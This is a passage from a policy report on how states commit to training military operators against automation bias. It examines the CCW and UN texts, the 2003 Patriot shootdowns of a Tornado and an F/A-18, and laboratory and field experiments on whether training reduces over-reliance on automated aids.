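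The United States proposed a change to paragraph 45, which appears to correspond to the Box V list of interfaces, guidance and training. Britain welcomed the change for clarifying "the relationship between the need to maintain accountability and automation bias". Ukraine also referred to proposals to move the two bias paragraphs to other parts of the text. The transcript does not include the American wording, but the change would probably have attached automation bias to the list that includes training, bringing the Geneva draft closer to paragraph G.

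In den Bosch circulated a revised draft the next morning, and one of his changes bears directly on training. Under the December text, states would ensure that a weapon's capabilities and limitations "are understood". According to the United Nations transcript, he told delegates that understanding was difficult to ensure, and that under the new version states would ensure only that the weapon "can be understood". His concern was reasonable, since no government can guarantee what a soldier understands. But a ministry can show that a weapon can be understood by producing a clear manual, while showing that its operators do understand it would require testing them.

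The experts adopted their final report by consensus on 4 September. The chair summarized it at a preparatory meeting the following week, transcribed in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. He again used the words "can be understood", so the final report seems to include that change.

What happened to the automation bias clause is less certain. In den Bosch did not list the bias paragraphs among his main changes on 3 September. In another United Nations transcript, a delegation supports the provisions on "unintentional bias and the automation bias", and the paragraph numbers it cites match the revised draft, so the clause was probably still there shortly before adoption. But at the preparatory meeting Austria complained that important paragraphs had been deleted and that a few delegations had demanded fundamental changes at the last minute. The adopted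 report probably names automation bias, but this is unconfirmed, as is whether it does so in a separate paragraph or alongside training.

The difference matters because of who joined the consensus. The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) puts the number of states at 128. Russia and China welcomed the report, and the United States did not block it. If the clause survived, it is the only commitment on automation bias in these texts that all three have accepted.

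### Two more years of talks

The CCW's review conference in November 2026 gave the experts two more years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. It could instead have made their elements the basis for a treaty negotiation. Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*, citing the Swiss broadcaster RTS, reported that a majority of countries supported a binding agreement and that the United States and Russia opposed one. Some delegations objected to the word "negotiate", so the conference settled on "develop".

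Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, told reporters that a binding instrument was still possible, according to Anews. The ICRC regretted the lack of a clear negotiating mandate, and Stop Killer Robots called the mandate "watered-down". Russia had already told the preparatory meeting that it saw no convincing case for new restrictions and that states should decide for themselves how to exercise human control.

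For operator training, the outcome means the wording can still change and no binding version is likely before late 2028. If the experts recommend a binding protocol, the choice between "should" and "must" that Ukraine raised will determine whether the measures on automation bias are duties or advice. Even a binding protocol would not cover decision-support systems.

### The UN General Assembly resolutions

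The UN General Assembly's resolutions on military AI cover a wider range of systems, but their main effect so far has been to organise discussion. Resolution 79/239, *Artificial intelligence in the military domain* (2024), affirms that international law applies throughout the life cycle of military AI. Resolution 80/58 passed in December 2025 by 167 votes to 5, with 5 abstentions. According to the UN voting record, the United States, Russia, Israel, North Korea and Burundi voted against. The resolution set up an informal exchange, held in Geneva in June 2026. Klare (2026) described the exchange in *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* as the first such gathering under UN auspices.

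It is unconfirmed whether either resolution mentions operator training or automation bias. In its 2025 submission, Canada hoped that future resolutions would go further on automation bias, which implies that it found resolution 79/239 insufficient on the subject. No 2026 successor to resolution 80/58 has been found. The 2026 resolution that the ICRC cited in November concerns autonomous weapons and calls for negotiations on an instrument. It had the support of 163 states.

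### The commitments compared

The table gives the Geneva draft in its December 2025 wording, before the changes of September 2026.

| Text | Who is trained | In what | When | Is automation bias named? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| REAIM Call to Action, February 2023 | Personnel who use AI | How users interact with and rely on AI systems | Not stated | No |
| Political Declaration, paragraph G, November 2023 | Personnel who use military AI or approve its use | Capabilities and limitations of the particular systems | Not stated | Yes, as a risk that training or understanding should mitigate |
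| REAIM Blueprint for Action, September 2024 | Not stated for training; "relevant personnel" should understand, explain, trace and trust outputs | Not stated; training programmes are a subject for further discussion | Not stated | No |
| GGE on LAWS rolling text, December 2025 | Operators of autonomous weapons and the responsible chain of command | Capabilities, limitations and anticipated effects; guidance and instructions | Before deployment and, as applicable, throughout the life cycle | Yes, as a separate measure |
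| REAIM Pathways to Action, February 2026 | Operators and the chain of command | Capabilities and limitations | Includes a structured phase before operational use | No |

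## The Patriot missile shootdowns of 2003

In March and April 2003, during the Iraq War, US Army Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen. Patriot tracks aircraft and missiles by radar and fires interceptors at those it classifies as threats. The Army had trained the crews to trust the system, and it was another twenty years before any state promised to mitigate automation bias. The crews had completed their training, so the cases show that completing training guarantees little by itself.

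Patriot's task in the war was to stop ballistic missiles. It had no assigned role against aircraft, but crews could defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radars.

### The Tornado

Tornado ZG710 was returning to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. The Royal Air Force names its crew as Flight Lieutenants Kevin Main and David Williams. At 02:48 local time on 23 March, the pilot had just begun his descent from about 18,000 feet. The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the RAF Board of Inquiry's findings, including what happened at the Patriot battery.

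The Patriot crew were watching for ballistic missiles when their radar picked up the Tornado. The symbol on their screen identified it as an anti-radiation missile coming directly towards them. The descending Tornado met the software's criteria for that label, which were very broad because programmers had based them on the many anti-radiation missiles available worldwide.

The crew could check the label with identification friend or foe (IFF), a radio signal to which a friendly aircraft replies automatically. Coalition aircraft used an unencrypted code, Mode 1, and the battery could also query an encrypted one, Mode 4. The battery's Mode 4 equipment worked, but nobody had loaded the Mode 1 codes, and the battery received no reply. The Tornado's IFF had a fault, most likely a power failure, and its aircrew may have had no warning of it. A power failure might have disabled Mode 1 as well, so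 loading the codes might not have prevented the shootdown. The board concluded only that the missing codes made the accident more likely.

The crew also could not easily consult anyone with a wider view of the airspace. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, and the crew could reach battalion headquarters only through a radio relay with a neighbouring battery. They had little to go on besides the symbol and the missing reply.

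The Patriot crew had about one minute to decide whether to fire on the Tornado, and they fired. The missile killed both airmen instantly. The crew had followed the rules of engagement for self-defence. If they had waited, Patriot would probably have reclassified the Tornado when its flight path changed, but the Army had trained them to "react quickly, engage early and to trust the Patriot system".

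The crew made a commission error by acting on the wrong label. It is harder to establish how far automation bias explains the error, because nobody knows what the same crew would have done with an unlabelled track that did not answer. Waiting would also have been dangerous if the missile had been real. Under the narrower definition in the 2026 West Point paper, much of the fault would lie with the leaders who told the crew to trust the system.

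### The F/A-18

After the Tornado was lost, some Patriot units put their launchers on standby, apparently because commanders wanted a second look before each engagement. Patriot could stay in automatic mode, in which it fires unless a person stops it, but it could not launch until someone made a launcher ready.

Hawley (2017), in *Patriot Wars*, describes how this precaution failed. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, had worked on Patriot since the late 1970s. By his account, radar interference created a false track, which the system reported as a ballistic missile. The tactical director, who oversaw several batteries from battalion level, ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." The director wanted only to prepare for an engagement, but the batteries were in automatic mode against ballistic missiles, so the first available launcher fired. The interceptor's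 own seeker found no ballistic missile, and the interceptor hit the F/A-18. Arms Control Wonk's *Patriot Performance in Iraq* identifies the dead pilot as Lieutenant Nathan White.

Other accounts, including a 2011 article by Hawley, state that Patriot classified the aircraft itself as a ballistic missile. Hawley's later version is more detailed, but official investigators cautioned that they often lacked the data to establish exact causes.

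The Patriot crew who shot down the Tornado chose to fire at a wrongly labelled aircraft. In the second case, according to Hawley, nobody meant to fire at that moment. The tactical director either did not know what the order would do or forgot under pressure. If the director did not know, the case supports the premise behind paragraph G of the Political Declaration, since a better understanding of the system could have prevented the launch. If the director forgot, another briefing would probably have made little difference.

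An Army board recommended reprimanding the director for failing to abort the interceptor in flight. Hawley thought this was unfair and attributed it to hindsight, because the crews had done what the Army trained them to do.

### What the inquiries blamed

The RAF board named eight factors in the loss of the Tornado and did not rank them. The right-hand column of the table is an inference from the board's findings.

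| Factor named by the RAF board | Could better training of Patriot crews have changed it? |
|---|---|
| Broad criteria for anti-radiation missiles | No, but crews could have learned how broad they were |
| Rules of engagement that let a crew fire on a misclassified aircraft | No |
| Firing doctrine and crew training | The training, yes; the doctrine, no |
| A battery operating largely alone | No |
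| Missing Mode 1 codes | Perhaps, if crews learned to give a missing reply less weight |
| Fault in the Tornado's IFF | No |
| Aircraft routes planned without regard to Patriot positions | No |
| Misleading instructions to aircrew on flying without IFF | No |

The board found the crew "fully trained", but criticised the training for teaching them to recognise generic threats, not false alarms or the threats specific to Iraq. The Ministry of Defence published eight of the recommendations that followed, and none of them deals with training Patriot crews. The US Army was responsible for that training, and the British asked their liaison officers to follow up on what the Americans did.

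The US Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Secretary of Defense, examined Patriot's performance across the whole war. The friendly-fire incidents included a third case, in which a US aircraft fired on a Patriot battery. The board's public summary identifies three shortfalls behind these incidents. The first was that Mode 4 identification friend or foe (IFF) "performed very poorly", as it had in many exercises, and the task force could not understand why nobody had fixed it. In Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), Philip Coyle, a former head of Pentagon testing, said that joint tests had exposed problems identifying friend or foe as far back as the early 1990s.

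The second shortfall was poor sharing of information between air-defence systems, which could leave a battery "very much alone". The board discussed trust in automation only under the third shortfall. Patriot's procedures, displays and software suited heavy missile attacks, and the Army had trained operators to trust the software. But in Iraq, Patriot batteries engaged nine ballistic missiles while the coalition flew some 41,000 sorties, or more than 4,000 friendly flights for every enemy missile.

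US Patriot units carried out eleven engagements in 2003, nine against ballistic missiles and two against friendly aircraft. The two wrongful shootdowns were 18% of those engagements, but with 41,000 sorties flown, they amounted to only about one per 20,000 sorties. When almost everything in the sky is friendly, even rare misclassifications make up a large share of the apparent threats, which makes it hard to teach a crew how far to trust the system. A crew who had learned only the per-sortie figure would trust a threat symbol far too much. Neither figure gives the system's true error rate, since crews may have dismissed other false tracks that nobody counted.

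The public summary lists training, along with software and displays, among the things to change so that operators have more control. The full report is classified, but *Training for Effective Human Supervisory Control of Air and Missile Defense Systems* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2006) quotes unclassified extracts that give training more prominence. In one, the board recommends training on "confusing and complex scenarios that contain unbriefed surprises".

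The board still judged Patriot's missile defence a substantial success. Crews engaged all nine missiles that threatened defended areas, and none caused damage or loss of life to coalition forces. A crew trained to doubt every track might not have shot down the Tornado, but it might also have let a missile through.

### Why drill did not produce expertise

Hawley uses the term "automation bias", though neither public summary does. In 2004 Major General Michael Vane, the Army's chief of air defence artillery, asked Hawley's laboratory how crews could stay vigilant through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley's team found that crews had relied too much on the automation, but traced this to decisions that designers, testers, trainers and commanders had made years earlier.

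Some of those decisions concerned the machine. One of the contractor's engineers told Hawley that Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, a system built to intercept nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works lower down, in crowded airspace where misidentification is more likely. Its automatic mode also gave operators few chances to influence an engagement.

Automation also changed what operators had to learn. Earlier crews controlled most of an engagement and learned the system by using it. Patriot crews mainly watched the system and had to step in when it was wrong. That takes knowledge of how the software reaches its conclusions, but the Army drilled crews in set procedures and treated success in the drills as proof that they were ready. Crews succeeded by responding quickly and correctly to a symbol, and did not have to work out whether the symbol was wrong. Hawley calls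 the result "brittle", his word for software that fails in unusual situations, because crews trained this way failed in the same situations as the system they were supposed to correct.

The 1991 Gulf War left the Army very confident in Patriot, and it then cut training time and staffed crews with less experienced soldiers. In an unpublished 1992 paper, Hawley had warned against relying on the automatic mode. He recalls an Army investigator telling him that the paper had "predicted everything that happened". He is an unusually well-informed witness, though not a neutral one. The Army's board of inquiry reached similar conclusions, criticising rote drills and a "blind faith in technology".

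### What Hawley recommended and what the Army adopted

Hawley's team asked the Army to give operators real control over engagements and to reconsider how much expertise they needed. In their 2006 report, they distinguished routine expertise, which operators use when the system works as it should, from adaptive expertise, which they need when it does not. They wanted training based on an analysis of the job, with qualified instructors, clear performance standards and feedback after each exercise. The central method was deliberate practice, in which trainees work through difficult cases chosen to extend their skill.

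The team tried this method with soldiers from an operational Patriot unit. Hawley reports positive results in *Not by widgets alone* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011) but gives no figures. The people who designed the training also ran the demonstration, so it is weak evidence that deliberate practice reduces automation bias.

The Army allowed units to acquire the training equipment but did not adopt the method, which the team considered the most important part. It did add a control called Weapon Safe, which requires an operator to consent to each engagement. This control replaced the practice of putting launchers on standby. By 2017, according to Hawley, the Army had also accepted that Patriot could be wrong and added more oversight of engagement decisions. Trainees practised handling incidents like those of 2003 and learned to question the system's classifications.

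Courses had not become substantially longer, however, and soldiers still moved on before they were fully proficient. Hawley estimates that reaching even a journeyman's level takes several years of full-time work. In tests of new Patriot software, crews continued to make mistakes like those of 2003, especially when events departed from the script. After one such test, the Pentagon's testing director, Michael Gilmore, said the system now required more expertise than the Army's training standard provided. Hawley's account ends in 2017 and predates the Pentagon's current training rules.

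### The Navy's different approach

The Navy's AEGIS system can identify threats and fire much as Patriot does. In their 2024 brief, Kahn and colleagues compare the two to show how an organisation can increase or reduce reliance on similar technology. Army guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement Patriot's default mode because a crew has so little time to stop a ballistic missile. The Navy had several qualified sailors identify each track, which they could do by hand even when AEGIS was in an autonomous mode. A Navy training manual from 1991 warned that IFF equipment might be malfunctioning.

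These differences show that the Army had alternatives, but the comparison draws largely on manuals and procedures, not on measurements of what crews did, so it cannot establish how much less sailors relied on their system. Under the Navy manual, sailors should send aircraft to look at a contact that gives no IFF reply, but assume that it is an enemy if time is short. A sailor following that advice in the Patriot crew's place might well have fired on the Tornado too.

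Kahn and colleagues also say the Defense Science Board found that the Army preferred automatic mode for its speed. The board's public summary says only that the operating protocol was "largely automatic".

### USS Vincennes

The shootdown of Iran Air Flight 655 in July 1988 complicates the contrast between an Army that trusted automation and a Navy that was sceptical of it. AEGIS correctly identified a civilian aircraft climbing after take-off, but the crew of the USS Vincennes reported a descending military aircraft and fired. They were fighting Iranian ships at the time, and intelligence had warned of an attack that weekend. An Iraqi jet had struck the USS Stark the year before.

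The evidence does not establish that the Navy had taught its sailors too much scepticism. The manual that Kahn and colleagues quote appeared three years after the shootdown, so it cannot show what the crew had learned. It is also disputed whether the crew rejected the correct data or never took it in. The Navy's later research on decisions under stress pointed to the design of the AEGIS display and to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that fits existing beliefs.

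*Machine Failing* (2024) argues that flaws in how the military buys systems and develops software contributed to both the Vincennes and Patriot shootdowns. It also describes the 2017 collision of the destroyer USS John McCain, which the Navy first blamed on the crew. Later investigations found problems with the ship's navigation software. On this view, training can at best partly remedy either kind of mistake.

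Teaching operators when to doubt the system might have saved the Tornado. The Vincennes crew, however, had accurate data and needed to read it correctly under fire, so a course that taught only distrust would not have helped them and could have made a similar mistake more likely.

### What the shootdowns imply for a promise to train

If paragraph G had existed in 2003, the Army could have cited the Patriot crew who shot down the Tornado as evidence that it was complying, because they had completed their training and followed the rules. More hours of the same training would have reinforced the habit of trusting the system and firing early. A ministry that reports how many operators it has trained therefore reveals little unless it also discloses whether they practised with false alarms and how often they caught them. The Army later taught operators to question the system, which is closer to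 what paragraph G requires, but experiments are needed to show whether such lessons change behaviour.

Most of the factors in the Tornado's loss were outside the Patriot crew's control, and the most immediate remedy was a restriction on firing rather than training. After the F/A-18 was lost, the Air Force barred Patriot units from firing without its permission, even in self-defence, and they fired no more missiles during the campaign. The order would have been dangerous if Iraq had launched more ballistic missiles, because there is often too little time to ask for permission.

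The United States already required "positive human control" over such systems, but nobody had clearly defined the term. According to Hawley, officials considered the requirement met even if it meant little more than "a warm body" at the controls. Without a clear definition, "sufficiently understand" could also be treated as met by very little.

Hawley's experience also made him doubt the value of any training for this job. People are poor at watching a reliable machine for hours and then correcting it within a minute. He wrote in 2017 that he was no longer sure what "adequately trained" meant for those who supervise a nearly autonomous weapon. If he is right, a state that fields such a weapon cannot keep its promise through training alone. It would also have to change the task by giving crews more time, better information or fewer decisions that depend on catching the system's mistakes.

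## Experiments on whether training reduces automation bias

Psychologists have been testing versions of the idea that knowing a system makes mistakes is enough for people to catch them since the 1990s. The early experiments used students in simulators, and more recent ones have used cadets and doctors.

### Students who knew their aid could fail

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick published the best-known early experiment in 1999, in *Does automation bias decision-making?* Skitka describes it in detail in *Automation*, a final report to NASA. Eighty undergraduates operated a simple flight simulator. They used a joystick to follow a moving target, and had to press a button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a marked point on a map. Half had a computer aid that announced these events. Across 100 events, the aid failed to announce an event six times and gave a wrong instruction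 six times. The students knew in advance that the aid could fail in both ways, and that the gauges and the map were always right.

Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, while students without it missed 0.18. By the measure used in the first section, that is an automation bias of about 38 percentage points. Students with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, and 23% of them followed all six, although their instruments showed each time that the aid was wrong. The aid was still worth having, because students who used it responded correctly to about 89% of events, compared with 84% for the others.

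These students underestimated how often the aid announced events, putting it at 81% when the true figure was 94%, but relied on it anyway. Those who thought it gave more wrong instructions made fewer errors, but they gave their estimates after the session. A student who had caught several wrong instructions would naturally report more of them, so the correlation does not show that knowing about the aid's mistakes prevented errors.

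In another of the studies, Skitka asked 70 students to imagine that they were flying an airliner with a failing engine. The computer indicated that one engine was failing, and the gauges indicated the other. The students made 18 decisions, and before each one they read how reliable each source was. They generally chose the more reliable source and showed no overall preference for the computer. Skitka concluded that people in the simulator made commission errors mainly because they failed to look at other information, not because they looked and discounted it. This would help explain why knowing a system's error rate helps so little, since people can use that knowledge only if they also look at the gauge. But failing to look can't be the whole explanation for commission errors, because in some of the earlier experiments that Lyell and colleagues cite, people followed wrong advice after viewing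 everything they needed to refute it.

In their 2010 review of this research, *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that automation bias affects experts as well as novices, and that training and instructions cannot prevent it. However, paragraph G calls only for mitigation, which is a lower standard than prevention.

### Warnings, orders to check, and practice with failures

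Skitka's team used the same simulator to compare three kinds of training. The 144 students worked alone or in pairs, and all knew that the aid was imperfect. The researchers told one group that they could check the aid's instructions against the gauges and map, and told a second group that they had to. They also required a third group to check, and taught them about omission and commission errors and how to avoid them.

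Students who were told only that they could check obeyed an average of 3.84 of six wrong instructions. Those ordered to check obeyed 3.31, which was not a reliable difference. Those given a lesson on automation bias obeyed 2.59, or 43%, about a third fewer than the first group. The lesson had no effect on omission errors. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick reported the same pattern when they published the study in an aviation psychology journal. A likely reason is that a wrong instruction prompts the student to look at the gauges, while catching an event that the aid has missed requires the student to keep looking without a prompt.

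The students took the test in the same session as the lesson, so the experiment cannot show whether the effect lasts for months. Skitka also reports no figures on whether the lesson made students reject more correct instructions, as the invented operator C did.

Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) trained people to run a simulated process plant with an aid that diagnosed faults. Some trainees experienced rare failures of the aid during training, while others were only told that failures could occur. Those who had experienced failures later checked the aid's diagnoses more thoroughly, but the experiment did not establish a matching drop in commission errors. A person can open the right display and still misread it, or stop checking too soon. A defence ministry that counted how often its operators opened the sensor image behind a label would therefore measure their checking, but might learn little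 about their errors.

The kind of failure that trainees experience also matters. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey ran a similar experiment with 24 participants, some of whom experienced faults that the automatic alarm missed. These participants later monitored the alarm more closely and made fewer omission errors than those who had only heard that it might fail. But they did not check the aid's diagnoses more closely or make fewer commission errors.

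The experiment had only 24 participants and could easily have missed a modest effect, so practice with missed alarms may still sometimes help against false advice. The results do suggest that trainees learn to doubt the specific function that failed. If an instructor plants only false targets, operators may learn to check every label but still assume that an empty screen means there are no targets.

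In *Misuse of automation*, Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey varied how long people worked with an aid before it failed, and found that a failure had a stronger effect than a run of good performance. That favours showing trainees a failure early, before they have spent weeks with a system that seems to be always right.

### General knowledge of AI and the curve

Teaching people about AI in general is cheaper than building failures into a simulator for every system. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) is the largest test of whether such knowledge reduces automation bias. Its survey covered about 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries: Australia, Britain, China, France, Japan, Russia, South Korea, Sweden and the United States. The figures here come from the preprint; *International Studies Quarterly* published the article in 2024.

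Respondents saw pictures of aircraft and decided whether each belonged to their own country's armed forces or to an adversary. After five practice rounds with feedback, they completed ten rounds in which they had 10 or 7 seconds and could not see the whole aircraft. In most rounds they gave an answer and then received a recommendation, supposedly from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, which they could follow or ignore. The survey described this adviser either as extensively tested and trained or as still undergoing testing. The recommendations were randomly right or wrong.

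Horowitz and Kahn then compared how often people changed their answer after AI advice with their background in AI. They measured familiarity by whether people had heard or read about AI, experience by programming and use of AI applications, and knowledge by two quiz questions so hard that only 25 respondents got both right. They combined these measures into an index from 0 to 1.

| Measure of AI background | Changed answer, lowest score | Changed answer, peak | Changed answer, highest score |
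|---|---|---|---|
| Familiarity | 19% | 29% | 22% |
| Knowledge | 22% | 25% | 16% |
| Experience | 20% | 25% | 18% |
| Combined index | 20% | 25% | 16% |

Horowitz and Kahn attribute the curve to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people with a little knowledge overestimate how much they understand. Someone who knows nothing about AI is wary of it, while someone who has read about its successes may know that AI is good at identifying aircraft but not how image classifiers fail. People need more knowledge to see both when the advice is useful and when to question it. If that is right, a one-day introduction to AI could leave soldiers more inclined to accept its mistakes.

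The explanation is plausible, but the experiment supports it less firmly than the curve suggests, because the percentages count every change of answer, including changes from wrong to right. A drop from 25% to 16% might mean that knowledgeable people resisted bad advice, or that they ignored good advice. An appendix partly addresses this by reporting how often changed answers were right among people who had done badly in practice. Those with little AI background were right about half the time when they changed an answer, and those with the most were right nearly 70% of the time.

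Most respondents were also close to guessing. They correctly identified an average of 2.65 of the five practice aircraft, and tossing a coin would average 2.5. It is reasonable for someone who cannot do the task to follow an adviser with a good reputation. An air-defence operator who can identify the aircraft but gives up a correct judgement because the system disagrees makes a different kind of mistake.

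The drop at the top of the scale is also smaller than it looks. The model gives a 16% chance of switching only at a score of 1, but the highest score anyone achieved was about 0.9. At that score it gives about 19%, almost the same as for people with no AI background. On the log-odds scale, the model's effect of AI background is 1.289 times a person's score minus 1.547 times its square, which peaks at a score of about 0.42. Three quarters of respondents scored below roughly 0.31, so for most people in the survey the model associates more knowledge with more switching. The raw averages peak earlier, near the average score, and then fall and level off.

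Finally, the experiment did not assign respondents their knowledge of AI. People who can program differ from people who cannot in many ways, and the survey could adjust for only a few of them. Respondents also learned nothing about the particular adviser except how thoroughly it had been tested. Paragraph G concerns the particular systems a person uses, and the experiment did not test that kind of knowledge, so it is better evidence against relying on a general AI course than against paragraph G.

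### From the general public to West Point

A survey of the public cannot show how soldiers' training and working conditions affect their reliance on an automated system. Horowitz and Kahn argued that ordinary adults were a fair substitute for the relatively junior personnel who identify aircraft, but soldiers practise a task until they are good at it. They may also work with one system for months, follow standing orders about when to accept its output, and know that a mistake could kill someone.

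As a first step towards testing whether training reduces automation bias, Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 West Point cadets in May 2025. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who had attended university and were no older than 25. After adjusting for age, sex, practice scores and views of AI, they estimated that cadets followed wrong AI advice less than half as often as the comparison group. Cadets did so in 3.9% of all the easier trials with AI advice, compared with 9.0% for the other group. In the easier trials where the advice was wrong, the rates were 8.3% and 18.2%.

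Kahn and colleagues suggest that the cadets' training helped, but acknowledge that they cannot prove it. The experiment had no untrained cadets for comparison. West Point selects its students, fewer than half of those invited completed the survey, and the public answered its survey in 2022, before ChatGPT made AI familiar. General knowledge of AI does not seem to explain the difference between the cadets and the public, because it had no significant effect in the study's model on who followed wrong advice.

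Skill at the task could also explain the difference. Cadets identified 77% of the practice aircraft, compared with 52% for the public. Practice scores had no significant effect in the model either, but five rounds are a crude measure of skill, so this result doesn't rule out the explanation.

Kahn and colleagues also report that cadets and the public showed similar rates of algorithm aversion, 44.4% and 45.1%, but these figures may not measure it well. Cadets had 516 of the easier trials with AI advice, and the advice was correct in about half of them, or roughly 258. The researchers count 229 of these as aversion. But people who can identify three aircraft in four would usually have given the right answer before seeing the advice, so in many of the 229 trials the cadets were probably just keeping a correct answer. It is therefore unclear whether they resisted bad advice because they judged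 it well or because they rarely changed their answers, whatever the advice.

Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as well tested (8.5%) as when it was described as still in testing (4.6%). The description made almost no difference to the comparison group from the public. Kahn and colleagues treat the cadets' response as a sign of good calibration, which it would be if the description were accurate. In the experiment, however, the "well-tested" adviser was no more likely to be right. This should worry the people who buy military AI, because officers who have learned to respect test results depend on someone reporting those results honestly.

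### Physicians who trained in AI

Medicine offers evidence from people with years of practice at the task. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish the product's credibility, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. Inexperienced radiologists' accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% when the suggestion was wrong.

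Those falls overstate automation bias, since correct suggestions may have raised the higher figures, but the difference between the groups is large. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a simulation with 20 radiology residents, also found that more advanced radiology training had a strong protective effect. Both results concern skill in reading images or assessing cases, not knowledge of AI. The REAIM Pathways call for a familiarisation phase. If crews saw only a system's successes during that phase, they would get the same preparation that Dratsch and colleagues used to make radiologists trust a fictitious product.

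In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025), a team led by Ihsan Ayyub Qazi at Lahore University of Management Sciences compared physicians trained in AI who received erroneous recommendations from a language model with others who received error-free ones. The physicians could choose whether to use the model. According to the trial's protocol, *Trust or Verify?*, the 50 participants were assigned at random, and the graders did not know which advice each had received.

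This is a sound way to measure how much bad advice harms trained people. It cannot show how much the training protected them, because no untrained physicians took part. The same limit applies to *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, a trial with 60 physicians who had all trained in AI.

The radiologists' task resembles that of an analyst who checks a label against a drone image, and there is no obvious reason why soldiers would be less susceptible to automation bias. Unlike radiologists, armed forces also face an enemy that tries to deceive the system. They get less chance to learn which outputs to doubt, because a crew that strikes a building may never find out who was inside, whereas doctors often learn later whether a diagnosis was correct.

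### Training compared with other remedies

Few experiments compare training with its alternatives in the same task. Skitka's team did, giving some students a second crew member and showing others the word "Verify" on the screen. The table combines those results with the Berlin experiment on missed alarms and a study of professional pilots by Mosier, Skitka and Heers.

| Measure | Participants | Commission errors | Omission errors |
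|---|---|---|---|
| Lesson on automation bias | 144 students | Fewer | No effect |
| Order to check every instruction | The same students | No reliable effect | No effect |
| "Verify" on the screen | The same students | No effect | No effect |
| Second crew member | The same students | No effect | No effect |
| Experience of missed alarms in training | 24 participants | No effect | Fewer |
| Accountability imposed by the experimenters | Professional pilots | No significant effect | No significant effect |

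The result for the second crew member is unwelcome because a second reviewer is an obvious safeguard. In this experiment, the partner also had to solve multiplication problems, which stood in for a co-pilot's other duties. A reviewer with nothing else to do might perform better. People also tend to make less effort when they share responsibility for a task.

Mosier and colleagues found that pilots who said they felt accountable for their performance checked the automation more often and made fewer errors, whether or not the experimenters had held them accountable. They found this only by looking back through the data, and careful pilots may just be more likely to feel accountable. Pilots also tended to remember seeing instrument readings that they expected but that had never appeared. An inquiry that relies on what operators say they checked could therefore be misled even if the operators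 are honest.

Another remedy is to make operators commit to their own judgement before they see the system's. Both aircraft experiments did this with every participant, so neither measured how much it helps. They may well understate how often people accept wrong labels from a system that shows its answer first, as many decision-support systems do. This remedy also takes time. If an analyst has to classify every vehicle in an image before the software does, the software saves very little work.

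Displaying a system's confidence is meant to help operators judge which outputs to doubt. The students in Skitka's engine exercise used such information well, but they had no other tasks and saw both sources side by side. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested the idea in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* with 72 AI-trained physicians, who each assessed six cases. According to DecenTrialz, a site that lists clinical trials, physicians in the intervention group saw both the language model's general accuracy and a colour-coded confidence signal for each case, so the trial cannot show which of the two matters. Colour coding also encourages operators to accept a mistake when the model gives a wrong answer with a high confidence rating.

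*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a 2026 review of medical education, reports that explanations of an AI's output do not consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes increase trust in wrong recommendations. It also notes that people defer more when an output is harder to check. Designers might therefore do better to show the sensor image next to the system's label than to have the system justify the label. Kahn and colleagues draw a similar lesson from Romeo and Conti's review, which favours designs that make people verify outputs independently.

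The effect of workload is hard to isolate. In Horowitz and Kahn's public survey, people were about 3.5 percentage points more likely to change their answers after AI advice in the harder rounds. Those rounds combined shorter viewing times with more hidden features, and people who can see less have better reason to accept advice. Parasuraman and Manzey found that people neglect to monitor automation mainly when other tasks compete for their attention, as the joystick task did in Skitka's simulator. If so, relieving an operator of a second task may help more than extra training, though none of these experiments compared the two directly.

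### Which training has support

The best-supported training exposes operators to the failures of the system they will use, including wrong outputs and missing ones. The evidence for it is modest and comes from small laboratory experiments, in which practice with missed alarms reduced omission errors and practice with wrong diagnoses increased checking. A lesson on automation bias is easy to add and may reduce commission errors. Practice at the task without the system also looks worthwhile, since more experienced radiologists resisted wrong suggestions better, although researchers did not assign experience at random.

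There is little evidence that just telling operators a system is imperfect, or ordering them to check it, reduces automation bias. Skitka's students knew that their aid failed and that their gauges did not, but they still followed most of the aid's wrong instructions. There is also no good evidence that a general course on AI reduces automation bias. A short course may increase it, if the rising part of Horowitz and Kahn's curve reflects the effect of knowledge and not just the kind of people who have it.

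This counts against reading paragraph G as requiring only that personnel understand a system's limits, because states could then meet the commitment with the kind of instruction that has performed worst in experiments. The other reading requires states to train people to resist automation bias by whatever method works. A few methods are worth trying, but there is no reliable estimate of how well they work on soldiers.

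A defence ministry could obtain that estimate by randomly assigning crews to its current course or to one with planted failures, then testing them again several months later. A search found no published experiment of this kind with military operators.

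## The United States: operator training and AI purchasing rules

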